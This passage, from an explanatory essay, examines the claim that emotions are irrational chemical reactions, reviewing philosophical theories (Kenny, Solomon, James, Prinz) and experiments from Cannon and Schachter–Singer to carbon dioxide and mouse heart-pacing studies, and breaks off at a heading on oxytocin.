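# Are emotions "irrational chemical reactions"? Emotion, physical explanation and responsibility

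## What does it mean to call an emotion an irrational chemical reaction?

Emotions are states such as fear, anger, grief, shame and joy. People usually feel them, usually have them about something that matters to them, and often feel pulled towards some action, such as running away or hitting back. Philosophers have disagreed about emotions since Plato, and psychologists joined the argument in the nineteenth century. Much of the argument is about what an emotion is and whether emotions make people more or less reasonable. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have settled neither question.

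Outside universities, people often say that an emotion is just a chemical reaction. They conclude that it is irrational and that, since nobody chooses their chemistry, nobody is to blame for what they feel, or perhaps for what they do because they feel it. This argument combines separate claims about physiology, reason, control and blame, and some of them could be true while others are false. Most of the vocabulary for analyzing it comes from a single example.

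### The parts of an emotion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) separates six components of intense fear, using the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear on the path. She evaluates the bear as dangerous. Her heart rate and blood pressure go up. She has an unpleasant feeling. Her upper eyelids rise, her jaw drops and her lips stretch sideways. She has an urge to run, and her attention narrows to the bear. Together these make up one *emotion episode*, a single occurrence of an emotion. An episode differs from a standing disposition, since someone can be afraid of dogs for thirty years while rarely feeling fear.

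Other emotions have the same kinds of parts, but the parts themselves differ. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Alea, who opens her fridge and finds spoiled food. She feels sick, her nose wrinkles, she thinks about how to get rid of the food, and she does not want to touch it. Her heart slows down. Bodily reactions therefore differ between emotions. Some emotions also lack parts that fear has. Regret has no typical facial expression, and sadness may involve no strong urge to do anything.

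Chemistry is plainly part of the hiker's fear. The American Museum of Natural History's *Your Emotional Brain* tells visitors that in danger the brain releases stress hormones that speed up a person's reactions, and that once the danger is over, other chemical signals calm the regions that produce fear. Nobody in the debate denies this, but they disagree about how much of the episode a chemical description captures.

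### What an emotion is about

The hiker's fear is about the bear, but her fast pulse is not about anything. Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*, which in this sense has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. Anger about an insult and grief over a death also have it. Euphoria and some depressions are harder cases, because a person can be elated about nothing in particular. Some theorists class these as moods, and some add that a mood is about the world as a whole.

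In his 1963 book *Action, Emotion and Will*, the British philosopher Anthony Kenny drew a distinction that later writers have kept. The *particular object* of an emotion is what the emotion is about, in this case the bear. The *formal object*, a term Kenny took from the medieval Scholastics, is the property the person implicitly ascribes to that thing by having the emotion. For fear, that property is danger. A reviewer of the book explains that the formal object of anger can be found by looking for a property that makes "I am angry because of this, and this does not have the property" a contradiction. The reviewer contrasts Kenny's view with the assumption that an emotion is an inner state that only happens to be attached to one thing or another. On that assumption, a person could be angry at receiving a benefit, or afraid of an event she knew was over. Some psychologists had tried to isolate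 pure anger in the laboratory, and then reported as a discovery that nobody can be angry at nothing.

The limit applies to how the person sees the thing, whatever the thing is really like. The chapter *The objects of emotions* (2009) allows for particular objects that are illusory. If the hiker has mistaken a tree stump for a bear, she is still afraid of something she takes to be dangerous. An emotion is *fitting* when its object really has the property that the person ascribes to it, so fear of the grizzly is fitting and fear of the stump is not.

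Fittingness lets people justify emotions as well as explain them. Suppose the formal object of anger is a slight, as the psychologist Richard Lazarus proposed (theorists still disagree about which formal object belongs to each emotion). Then someone who is angry with a colleague can justify the anger by pointing to the colleague's sneering tone, because a sneer is a slight. Someone asked to justify the taste of chocolate has no comparable reason to give.

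An emotion's object also differs from its cause. In *Emotions and Choice* (1973), the American philosopher Robert Solomon gives the example "I am angry at John for stealing my car." If John never took the car, his theft cannot have caused the anger, but the anger is still about the theft. The cause might instead be too little sleep and too much coffee, though the man is not angry about either. Solomon added that an emotion is about its object only under certain descriptions. If the car was built in Youngstown, Ohio, the owner is angry about the theft of his car, not about the theft of a car built in Youngstown. A blood test could in principle detect the coffee, but someone would normally have to ask the man to learn what he is angry about.

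### Three traditions

Theorists mostly agree on the typical parts of an emotion episode but disagree about which of them make it an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their answers into three traditions. In the feeling tradition, an emotion is a conscious experience. The best-known version is William James's theory of 1884, on which fear is the feeling of one's own bodily changes. In the evaluative tradition, an emotion is essentially a way of evaluating a situation. On the simplest theory of this type, judgementalism, anger is a judgement that someone has wronged you. In the motivational tradition, an emotion is a state of readiness to act that is urgent enough to interrupt whatever the person was doing. Many recent theories combine elements of all three.

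### The slogan and its history

In the Nautilus interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, the historian said that fear, anger, love or any other human emotion is "in the end just a biochemical process." He compared diagnosing anger to diagnosing flu. A man asked what he is angry about might deny being angry, Harari said, but a system monitoring his heart, brain and blood pressure could detect the anger without asking and rate it 6.8 out of ten. That score would measure how angry the man is, but not what he is angry about. Harari was discussing surveillance rather than blame, though he also said later in the interview that people are not free to choose their desires.

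Popular versions of this claim tend to be about love. Inside Science's *The Science Of Love* (2013) told viewers that love "truly is a chemical reaction." According to TV Tropes' *Rick Potion #9*, the scientist Rick Sanchez in the animated comedy *Rick and Morty* tells his grandson that love is "just a chemical reaction that compels animals to breed," then advises him to rise above it and focus on science.

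The "chemical reaction" part of the slogan also has a much broader form. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, opened his 1994 book *The Astonishing Hypothesis* by proposing that a person's joys and sorrows are "no more than the behavior of a vast assembly of nerve cells" and their molecules. He said the same of memories, ambitions and the sense of free will. Anyone who argues from his hypothesis to a low opinion of emotions therefore needs to explain why the argument doesn't apply equally to ambitions and memories.

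The rest of the slogan is much older than biochemistry. In *Introduction to Volume I* of a large Routledge guide to emotion theory, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino identifies two influential assumptions from ancient Greece. One is that emotions are things that affect us, not things we do; Aristotle called them *pathê*. The other is that emotions oppose reason, as in Plato's picture of wild horses controlled by a charioteer. Aristotle also had a counterpart to the chemical description. He thought a natural scientist would define anger as a boiling of the blood and heat around the heart, while a student of argument would define it by the slight that provokes it and the impulse to revenge. He treated these as two approaches to the same thing. The slogan uses a description of emotions to support a conclusion about blame. Scarantino concludes from the history of emotion theory that theorists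 have used emotion concepts both to describe nature and to praise, blame and educate one another, and that a concept that works well for one purpose need not work well for the other.

In 1973 Solomon described this mixture as the ordinary view, which he went on to reject. He wrote that people typically think of emotions as things that happen to them, and take them for "the hallmark of the irrational and the disruptive." Theorists had long identified emotions with sensations, and more recently with physiological disturbances. He thought everyday speech reflected this view when it described people as struck by jealousy, driven by anger or paralysed by fear, and he called the claim that emotions are irrational a near-platitude.

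### The argument in steps

Few people who use the slogan spell out the reasoning behind it. A fair reconstruction goes like this:

1. Every emotion is a physiological process, a matter of hormones, neurotransmitters, nerve cells and changes in organs such as the heart.
2. Physiological processes have physical causes and do not have reasons. A fever has a cause, but nobody runs a fever on the strength of good evidence.
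3. So emotions do not answer to reasons, or answer to them badly. They are irrational.
4. A process with purely physical causes happens to a person, whatever she thinks about it. So her emotions are not up to her.
5. People are responsible only for what is up to them.
6. So no one is responsible for an emotion, and no one is fully responsible for what they do from one.

Calling an emotion an irrational chemical reaction can involve four claims. The *physical claim* is that every emotion is a physiological process. The *irrationality claim* is that emotions do not answer to reasons, or answer to them badly. These are separate charges, since philosophers call things like digestion, which do not answer to reasons at all, arational, while a bad inference does answer to reasons and fails to meet them. The *control claim* is that emotions happen to people and are not up to them. The *excuse claim*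 is that people are therefore not responsible, or are less responsible, for their emotions and for acts done from them.

The steps between the claims need as much defense as the claims themselves. The irrationality claim follows from the physical claim only if a physical process cannot also be a response to a reason, and the excuse claim follows from the control claim only if responsibility requires control. The physical claim is easy to grant if it means only that every emotion episode involves bodily chemistry. The argument relies on a stronger sense, in which the whole episode is a physiological process, including the hiker's taking the bear to be dangerous.

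Many people have held some of the four claims without the others. The American Museum of Natural History comes close to the physical claim when it says that brain chemicals control emotions, though it adds that there is no single chemical for love or for hate. It also explains that emotions tell people what events mean to them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that emotions have no bearing on reasons. The Stoics thought most emotions irrational because they took them to be mistaken judgements about what matters, not because of chemistry. They did not think people helpless either, since the Stoic philosopher Seneca urged his readers to get rid of anger altogether. Kant was just as suspicious of emotions, although he classed them as motivations. Rick Sanchez's advice to rise above love makes sense only if the control claim is false, or at least exaggerated.

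Solomon rejected all four. He denied that an emotion is a physiological occurrence, held that emotions are rational and serve a person's purposes, and argued that people choose their emotions much as they choose a course of action and are therefore responsible for them. But in a footnote he allowed that his analysis was compatible with a theory on which everything has a cause, and he did not try to resolve the problem of free will.

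### Responsibility for a feeling and for an act

The excuse claim covers both emotions and the actions they lead to, and the slogan does not distinguish them. Suppose the hiker runs and leaves behind a companion with a sprained ankle. Hardly anyone would blame her for being afraid, since her fear was fitting, but a person could think that she had no choice about the fear and still ought to have stayed. A person might also be open to criticism for an emotion he never acts on. If a man resents his sister's success for years but treats her perfectly well, any criticism of him would have to be for the resentment.

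People criticise one another for feelings alone. A reader asked the philosopher Sean Greenberg (2005) how anyone could be responsible for an emotion that involved no decision. Greenberg replied that emotions seem to come over us without our control, yet we expect certain emotions of people and fault them for having the wrong ones. Nobody faults a person for being in pain, though pain is just as passive. He concluded that the lack of a decision cannot by itself be an excuse, and he thought the difference was that emotions are sensitive to reasons and pains are not. His view grants much of the control claim but rejects the excuse claim.

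When people apply the chemical excuse to acts, they usually say "my brain made me do it." The Conversation's *My brain made me do it, but does that matter* tests this excuse on Brian, who lets someone down because he would rather watch a film. Brian says that activity in his brain produced the behaviour. But his desire consisted of that activity, so he has only said, in technical language, that he did it because he wanted to. If he had chosen to go, other neurons would have fired and he would have reached for the car keys. This reply works against Brian's excuse, since he had an evening to think it over. It applies to the hiker only if she also chose what she did in her fright, and the physical claim does not settle whether she did.

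## Is an emotion the feeling of a bodily change?

Someone could accept that bodily changes are part of fear without thinking they are all of it. The American psychologist and philosopher William James, in *What is an Emotion?* (1884), held that fear is simply the feeling of those changes. His theory is the strongest philosophical precursor of the slogan that emotions are "irrational chemical reactions", though he reached it mostly by examining his own emotions, without appealing to chemistry.

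### What James and Lange proposed

On the ordinary account of fear, someone meets a bear, is frightened, and therefore trembles and runs. James thought this order was wrong. On his account, the sight of the bear directly sets off changes in her heart, breathing, glands, skin and muscles, and her fear is her feeling of these changes as they happen. People are therefore afraid because they tremble, and sorry because they cry. James accepted that the sight of a bear might also lead a person to judge that she had better run, but he thought she would not be afraid if she made only that judgement.

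William James needed to show that a sight can affect the body without first causing an emotion. He recalled that at seven or eight he stirred a bucket of horse's blood with a stick, felt only curiosity, and fainted. He compared an animal to a lock that only certain keys will open, so an egg fascinates a hen but leaves a dog indifferent.

Insults are harder for James to explain, because no nervous system evolved to respond to a snub in the street. He replied that a reaction that evolved for one trigger can acquire others, and that anger is triggered by perceiving another person's ill will. But someone who perceives ill will has already recognized something very like a slight, so James's "perception" includes part of the evaluation that he wanted to leave out of the emotion. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, still considers it a major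 weakness that the theory does not explain why some events make people run away and others do not.

James called his next argument the vital point of the theory. He asked readers to imagine being furious and then to take away every bodily feeling, including the pressure in the chest, the flushed face, the clenched teeth and the impulse to act. He found that no rage remained, only a cool judgment that somebody deserved punishment. Grief without tears or a pang in the breastbone would be only the knowledge that something deplorable had happened.

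If this argument works, it shows that nobody can be enraged without bodily feelings, but not that rage consists only of those feelings, just as bread requires flour but contains other ingredients. James's list also includes an impulse to act, which is hard to class as a sensation. And the argument depends on introspection, though James admitted that some of the people he asked said their introspection did not agree with his.

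James applied the theory only to what he called the standard emotions, those with a distinct bodily expression, such as fear, anger and surprise. He thought people had some control over these emotions. If the feeling follows the bodily changes, a person should be able to change the emotion by changing what her body is doing. James therefore recommended going through the outward motions of cheerfulness to cure gloom. A friend who suffered attacks of dread told him that they seemed to end as soon as he could breathe deeply and hold himself upright.

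The Danish physician Carl Georg Lange published a similar theory in 1885, so psychologists call it the James–Lange theory. Lange based his account on a single bodily system, the nerves that widen and narrow the blood vessels. In *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions* (1927), the physiologist Walter Cannon quotes Lange's claim that we owe "our joys and sorrows, our happy and unhappy hours" to this system. Part of Lange's evidence was that wine, opium and cold showers change people's feelings by changing their bodies. The joint label may be unfair to him because, according to *Lange vs James on Emotion, Passion, and the Arts* (2019), he was more cautious than James allowed, and some standard criticisms of the James–Lange theory do not apply to what he wrote.

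### Cannon's objections

Cannon had physiological evidence that James and Lange had lacked. People feel little in their internal organs, and surgeons had found that they could cut or burn a conscious patient's gut without causing any discomfort. The stomach glands take about six minutes to respond to a nerve signal, while people often react emotionally to a picture within 0.8 seconds. Cannon added that injections of adrenaline usually produced the bodily changes without a real emotion.

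Cannon's most influential objection was that very different emotions share the same internal changes. In strong excitement the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for effort, acts more or less as a unit. The heart speeds up, the pupils widen, digestion stops, and sugar and adrenaline enter the blood. Cannon found these changes in both fear and rage, and most of them in fever, exposure to cold, suffocation and abnormally low blood sugar. If an emotion were the feeling of these changes, he argued, fear and rage should feel alike, and a chill or a fever should feel like both.

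James's defenders replied that the difference between fear and rage might lie in the muscles. Cannon answered that James had given the muscles only a minor role, and that sensations of posture had no emotional quality in patients with damage near the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Cannon was right that James thought most of the felt emotion came from the internal organs. But James had also insisted that the muscles are continuously at work in every mood, so his defenders' reply fit his theory.

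Cannon proposed that the thalamus adds emotional quality to a sensation at almost the same moment as it triggers the changes in the body. This theory is as physical as James's. Cannon's objections to James therefore count against identifying fear with what a person feels in her chest and stomach, but not against the claim that emotions are physical.

### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

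Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) carried out the largest test of this question in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*. They combined 202 laboratory studies of 8,443 healthy adults in all. Each study induced an emotion, for example with a film or a remembered event, and compared the participants' bodily state with a resting baseline. The researchers extracted 739 measurements of change in heart rate, blood pressure, sweating, breathing and other functions that the autonomic nervous system controls.

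The table gives some of their averages in standard deviations, so 0.5 is a medium-sized rise above baseline. A dash marks a combination with fewer than four results, which the researchers considered too few to interpret.

| Measure | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Sadness | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.45 | – |
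| Bursts of sweating | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.41 | – |

Siegel and colleagues found no bodily change unique to one emotion. Anger and fear, the pair that Cannon cared about most, looked especially similar. Breathing sped up more in anger, but the studies disagreed so widely that the averages mean little. The researchers also trained a computer program to use the whole pattern of changes to sort cases into six categories, the five emotions and a neutral state. It was right in 76 of 241 cases (31.5%), barely better than the 31.1% it would have scored by always guessing anger, the correct answer in 75 cases.

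These results only partly support Cannon. He expected strong emotions to produce one uniform reaction, but the meta-analysis found that reactions varied a great deal within each emotion and overlapped between emotions. Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of its senior authors, had predicted this because, in her theory, the brain constructs an emotion by giving meaning to variable bodily changes.

Other psychologists do find distinct patterns. Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies in 2010 and concluded that anger changes the body in a consistent way. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* summarises her findings as a rise in heart rate, a fall in heart rate variability, and an increase in the blood vessels' resistance to blood flow. Siegel and colleagues objected that she had counted the most common result without weighting studies by size, and had not compared the emotions with one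 another. Kreibig and others have suggested that researchers would distinguish anger from fear if they measured resistance in the blood vessels more often. The meta-analysis cannot rule this out, because resistance rose clearly and consistently in its eight results for anger but it had only one result for fear.

Robert Levenson instead attributes the weak results to the films and pictures used in laboratories, which may be too mild to produce the real pattern. Siegel and colleagues found that the method and quality of the studies explained very little of the variation, but they could not test emotions as strong as those of someone who has met a bear.

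Several teams have trained programs that tell emotions apart within a single experiment, but two of these teams used the same music and films and found different patterns. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) notes that such studies usually begin with the researchers' own categories and choose material that separates them as sharply as possible. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes a more modest position, that each emotion has a typical pattern from which individual episodes may depart. Bodily measures may also track broader qualities of emotion. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (2020), heart rate is related to how pleasant an emotion is, and sweating to how intense it is.

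James could accept most of this. He wrote in 1894 that fear of getting wet is not the same as fear of a bear. His theory requires only that emotions that feel different also differ in the body, not that all fears are alike. But then he has to explain why both are fear. The obvious answer is that both present something as dangerous, and danger is not a bodily change.

### Emotion with less feedback from the body

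James said his theory would be refuted if someone had lost all feeling in her body and still had the same emotions. He then added a postscript about a patient who seemed to fit, a fifteen-year-old shoemaker's apprentice treated by a doctor named Strümpell. The boy had no sensation except in one eye and one ear, yet he showed shame when he soiled his bed and grief when he could no longer taste a favourite dish. He also quarrelled with the attendants and was afraid of punishment. James replied that the boy might have shown the outward signs without the feelings, since nobody had asked him what he felt.

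Cannon faced the same reply to his evidence from animals. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had cut the nerves connecting dogs' brains to their internal organs, and one dog showed as much anger, joy and fear as before. Cannon's own team removed the sympathetic nerves from cats, which still hissed and growled at a barking dog. The only difference was that their hair did not stand up. Cannon conceded that these experiments did not settle what the animals felt.

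In 1966, the psychologist George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal cord injuries, who reported less intense fear and anger than before they were injured. The loss was greater in men whose injuries were higher up the spine. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, describe two later studies with similar findings. Montoya and Schandry (1994) found that injured people had less intense emotions than healthy people and perceived their internal bodily signals less accurately. Across the participants, those who perceived these signals better tended to have stronger emotions. Pistoia and colleagues (2015) found that people with complete injuries had difficulty rating their own emotional reactions to frightening and angry scenes, although they recognised emotions in faces normally.

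*Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* (2021) describes the evidence from spinal patients as mixed and notes that some studies found no clear change.

Spinal injury is an imperfect test in any case. Lucci and colleagues note that it often brings depression, anxiety and chronic pain, each of which can alter emotion, and that patients are also coping with a changed life. They suggest comparing these patients with people who have suffered another serious loss, such as the removal of a breast. Bodily responses also continue after the injury. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) cites evidence that the sympathetic system can become overexcitable once the brain no longer controls it. The vagus nerve, which Sherrington also had to cut in his dogs, runs outside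 the spinal cord, so the injury does not cut it.

Some diseases weaken the autonomic responses themselves. Balconi, Pala and colleagues (2016), in *Facial feedback and autonomic responsiveness reflect impaired emotional processing in Parkinson's Disease*, showed emotional pictures to 20 patients and 34 healthy people. The patients' autonomic responses were impaired, but they rated how pleasant and how arousing the pictures were much as the healthy people did. James could have answered this too, since he thought a person could judge a scene to be horrible without feeling horror. Facial paralysis is a narrower test. *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* (2013) cites patients who could not move their faces but had normal emotions, and concludes that feedback from the body may intensify an emotion but does not seem necessary to produce it. That conclusion fits the spinal studies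 better than James's original claim does, since his claim implies that without any bodily feeling there would be no fear at all.

### Can a bodily feeling be about a bear?

Even if every emotion had its own distinct bodily pattern, James's theory would still face a problem. People can justify their anger, but a mere sensation is not the kind of thing that can have reasons in its favour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a major obstacle for James. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents the difficulty as a dilemma. The feeling of a racing heart is either about nothing or about the heart, but the hiker's fear is about the bear.

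James's partial answer was that the sight of the bear and the feelings from the body combine in consciousness, so that the person experiences the bear itself in an emotional way. This gives the emotion an object, but the object comes from the sight of the bear. James's answer does not explain why the bodily feeling should present the bear as dangerous, or how the feeling could be mistaken.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz tried to fill this gap in *Gut Reactions* (2004). He agreed with James that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes but denied that this makes them about the body. He borrowed the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. A smoke alarm is a rough example. Particles in the air trigger it, but people install it to warn them of fire, so its noise means fire even when burnt toast sets it off and the alarm is false.

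Prinz gave the same kind of account of fear. Danger makes the heart race and the muscles tense, and the brain registers these changes. Evolution and learning have given people this reaction because danger tends to set it off. The inner state that registers the changes therefore represents danger, even though it responds most directly to the heart and muscles. It is accurate when the hiker meets a bear and inaccurate when she meets a tree stump. A theory can thus treat an emotion as both wholly bodily and about something, so the fact that an emotion is a bodily process does not by itself show that it is about nothing.

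Prinz's idea also weakens Cannon's objection. Two reactions that felt the same could still represent different things if they had different functions, just as identical bells can mean fire in one building and lunch in another. But this would not explain why fear and anger feel different.

The alarm comparison is limited, however, because an alarm can be wrong but not unreasonable. If the stump looked exactly like a bear in the dusk, the hiker's fear was mistaken but reasonable, and the function of her bodily reaction does not by itself explain how a mistaken fear can be reasonable. Prinz also needed a separate perception or thought to explain why she fears this bear and not danger in general. Reisenzein (2014) reports a historical objection from the philosopher John Deigh, that James wanted to overthrow the classical theories in which emotions represent the world, while Prinz used James's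 theory to bring that representation back. This is a fair objection to the label "neo-Jamesian," but it doesn't affect Prinz's argument.

In *The Emotions* (2000), the British philosopher Peter Goldie explained emotional feeling through what he called *feeling towards*, a kind of feeling directed at things in the world, rather than through bodily sensation. On his view, the hiker feels fear towards the bear as a parent feels tenderness towards a child, without first having to notice her pulse and connect it to the animal. Demian Whiting, who defends the theory that emotions are just feelings, denies that feelings are directed at anything. For him, fear of a bear is a feeling with no object, together with the perception or thought of the bear that causes it.

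Whiting's theory fits the slogan much better than Prinz's. If Whiting is right, the feeling in a man's anger about his stolen car is no more reasonable or unreasonable than an itch. But the man also believes that John took the car, and evidence can count for or against that belief. If a friend proves that John was abroad that week, the man's anger at John will usually fade, though nobody would expect the same news to stop an itch.

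## Can a drug or hormone produce an emotion by itself?

If emotions are literally chemical reactions, the right chemical should produce an emotion even in a person who has nothing to be emotional about. For fear, the obvious chemical to try is adrenaline, a hormone that the adrenal glands release into the blood when someone is frightened or enraged. Doctors could already inject it in the early twentieth century, so they could test the idea long before anyone could observe a living brain at work.

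### Adrenaline and "as if" emotions

In 1924 the Spanish physician Gregorio Marañon reported the effects of injecting 210 patients with adrenaline. About 71% reported only physical symptoms, such as a pounding heart and trembling. The other 29% used emotional words, but most of them said they felt *as if* they were afraid, or *as if* they were expecting a great joy. Marañon called these cold emotions. Cannon used this work to argue against James.

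A few patients did have real emotions after the injection. Marañon had talked to them about something that mattered to them, such as their sick children or dead parents. They had stayed calm when he raised these subjects before the injection, but the same conversation moved them afterwards. The adrenaline seems to have strengthened emotions that were already about something. However, Marañon had only his patients' reports, and it is hard to know what someone means by feeling "as if" afraid. She might have a weak but real fear that she knows is groundless.

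### The Schachter and Singer experiment

The American psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer thought the "as if" reports showed that bodily arousal is only one part of an emotion. On their two-factor theory, arousal determines how strong an emotion is, and the person's understanding of the situation determines which emotion it is. They predicted that someone who is aroused without knowing why will look for an explanation in his surroundings, so the same injection could make one man cheerful and another angry. They also predicted that a man who knows the injection caused his symptoms will not become emotional because of them.

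Schachter and Singer published their test in 1962. The participants were 184 male students who believed they were helping to test how a vitamin affects eyesight. Most received adrenaline. The *informed* group was told its real effects, which were shaking hands, a pounding heart and a warm face. The *ignorant* group was told that the injection had no side effects. The *misinformed* group was told that it might cause numb feet, itching and a slight headache, none of which adrenaline was likely to cause. A fourth group received a salt-water placebo and the same explanation as the ignorant group.

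Each man then waited with another student who was secretly working for the experimenters. With some participants, this confederate acted euphoric, throwing balls of paper at a wastebasket, flying paper planes and playing with a hula hoop. Other participants filled in a long questionnaire alongside a confederate who acted angry. The questions became increasingly insulting, and one asked how many men the student's mother had had affairs with, with "4 and under" as the lowest answer. The confederate eventually tore up his copy and walked out.

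Observers behind a one-way mirror scored how far each participant joined in. The men also rated their happiness and irritation, each from zero to four, and the researchers subtracted irritation from happiness to get a mood score. They left the misinformed group out of the anger condition.

| Group | Mood with euphoric confederate | Euphoric behaviour | Mood with angry confederate | Angry behaviour |
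|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.98 | 12.72 | 1.91 | −0.18 |
| Ignorant | 1.78 | 18.28 | 1.39 | 2.28 |
| Misinformed | 1.90 | 22.56 | – | – |
| Placebo | 1.61 | 16.00 | 1.63 | 0.79 |

Among the men given adrenaline, knowing the cause of their symptoms had roughly the effect the theory predicted. The ignorant men were happier than the informed men with the euphoric confederate, and behaved more angrily with the angry one. But the ignorant men should also have been more emotional than the placebo group, because only they had drug-induced arousal to explain. All four averages differed in that direction, but only the difference in angry behaviour was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily produce. Even in the anger condition, the average man did not report more anger than happiness. Schachter and Singer thought the students were reluctant to complain to researchers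 who were giving them course credit.

Schachter and Singer also suspected that some of the ignorant men had guessed that the injection had caused their symptoms. Excluding these men widened the gap with the placebo group, but the researchers did so after seeing how the men had behaved.

*Deconstructing the "Two Factors"* (Dror, 2017) traces the two-factor theory to Schachter's earlier research on social influence. This helps explain why the experimenters used another person's behaviour to suggest an emotion. It also points to a weakness in the design, since a man who joins in a game with paper planes may only be going along with his companion.

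### Later tests of the two-factor theory

Schachter and Ladd Wheeler soon tested the theory again, this time on amusement. They gave people adrenaline, a placebo or chlorpromazine, a sedative that should dampen arousal, before showing them a film. The adrenaline group looked the most amused and the sedated group the least. But Replication Index, a blog that criticises weak statistics in psychology, points out that the difference between adrenaline and placebo was not statistically significant. Schachter and Wheeler admitted that the corresponding differences in the first experiment had been significant "at best, at borderline levels," yet concluded that the two experiments consistently supported the theory.

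The blog concludes that the theory never had empirical support. This slightly overstates the case, because a small effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance in an experiment of this size. Averages that repeatedly differ in the predicted direction are weak evidence that adrenaline has a small effect, but they give no reason to expect a large one.

The blog also quotes a letter, reported by Dror, in which Schachter complained that the journal had printed "ns" (not significant) beside results in four of the 1962 tables. He said the entries were meaningless because "Nothing was tested." Readers therefore cannot treat those entries as evidence against the theory, or the untested differences as evidence for it.

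Two attempts to replicate the experiment failed in 1979. Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo repeated the euphoria condition and found that men with unexplained arousal were no more euphoric than men given a placebo. Men given larger doses of the drug felt worse. Christina Maslach used hypnosis instead of a drug, suggesting to people that their hearts would race and that they would forget why. These people reported negative emotions whether the confederate was happy or angry. *Psychophysiological consequences of unexplained arousal* reports a similar result in nine highly hypnotisable people, whose mood was much worse when they had forgotten the source of their arousal than when they remembered it. Unexplained arousal seems to be unpleasant from the start, whereas Schachter and Singer had treated it as a neutral state that could become any emotion.

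Rainer Reisenzein reviewed two decades of research on the theory in 1983. He found no convincing evidence that emotions come from labelling unexplained arousal, and little evidence that reducing arousal in the body weakens them. The evidence did support one prediction, that arousal from an unrelated source can intensify an emotion if the person is mistaken about where the arousal came from.

Joanne Cantor, Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant had shown this in 1975 by asking men to exercise and then watch an erotic film. The film excited them most after a delay, when their bodies were still aroused but they believed they had recovered. It did not have this effect right after the exercise, when they could still tell why their hearts were beating fast. An experiment in 1994 also gave some support to the theory's bolder prediction. The researchers exposed people to positive, negative or neutral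 ideas. Those who then exercised and rated their feelings after a delay gave the most extreme ratings, in the direction of the earlier ideas.

The most famous demonstration has not replicated as well. In 1974 Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron reported that men who met an attractive woman on a high, swaying bridge were more likely to telephone her afterwards than men who met her on a low, solid one. They suggested that the men had mistaken some of their fear for attraction. *Some evidence for heightened sexual attraction under conditions of high anxiety*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists four studies from 1979 in which frightening circumstances did not increase attraction.

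Reisenzein still thinks an emotion involves both a feeling and the person's understanding of events. But he now thinks the feeling is pleasure or displeasure, and that it need not come from the body. He also thinks an evaluation of events causes the feeling, so the person doesn't have to work out where it came from.

### Carbon dioxide and a racing heart

Adrenaline may be the wrong chemical to test, since carbon dioxide is much better at producing fear. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, healthy volunteers took two breaths of gas containing carbon dioxide. The higher the concentration, the more fear and panic symptoms they reported, and their condition met the psychiatric criteria for panic. But *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* cites evidence that only half of healthy participants reported more fear or anxiety after two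 breaths at concentrations between 9% and 35%. People with panic disorder are the most sensitive.

Some of the best evidence comes from patients with Urbach–Wiethe disease. This rare genetic illness can destroy the amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain that many researchers consider central to fear. One such patient, known as SM, showed no fear of snakes or horror films. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that SM and two other patients all panicked after breathing 35% carbon dioxide, compared with three of twelve healthy people. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* interprets the higher rate as a sign that an intact amygdala may help hold back panic. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* describes a proposal that the response to carbon dioxide depends on a wider network, including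 the hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem.

So a chemical can produce fear when there is nothing dangerous in the room, even in a woman who is not afraid of snakes. But carbon dioxide also builds up in the blood during suffocation, and breathing it can make a person feel desperately short of air. As far as she can tell, she is in danger. Her fear may then be about suffocation, in which case it is unfitting, since these gas mixtures contain plenty of oxygen. Or the gas may cause the fear directly, and the thought of suffocating may come afterwards. We can't tell from the experiments which happens first.

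Hsueh and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, tested an idea closer to James's by speeding up the hearts of mice. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle, then paced the heart with light at up to 900 beats per minute. In one task the mice pressed a lever to get water. When pressing carried a risk of a shock, the mice with paced hearts sought water less. Using light to silence the posterior insula, a brain region that processes signals from the heart, reversed this effect. All the mice then completed the task, and after a shock they returned to the lever almost as quickly as normal.

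Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote (2023), in *Cardiac optogenetics*, note that the pacing caused an anxiety-like state in risky settings but not in safe ones. The experiment is good evidence for the direction of causation that James proposed, because the experimenters changed the heartbeat first and the behaviour followed. But a fast heartbeat did not make the mice anxious by itself; it made them more cautious when there was already something to be cautious about, much as adrenaline strengthened the feelings of Marañon's patients about their families.

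### Oxytocin and trust

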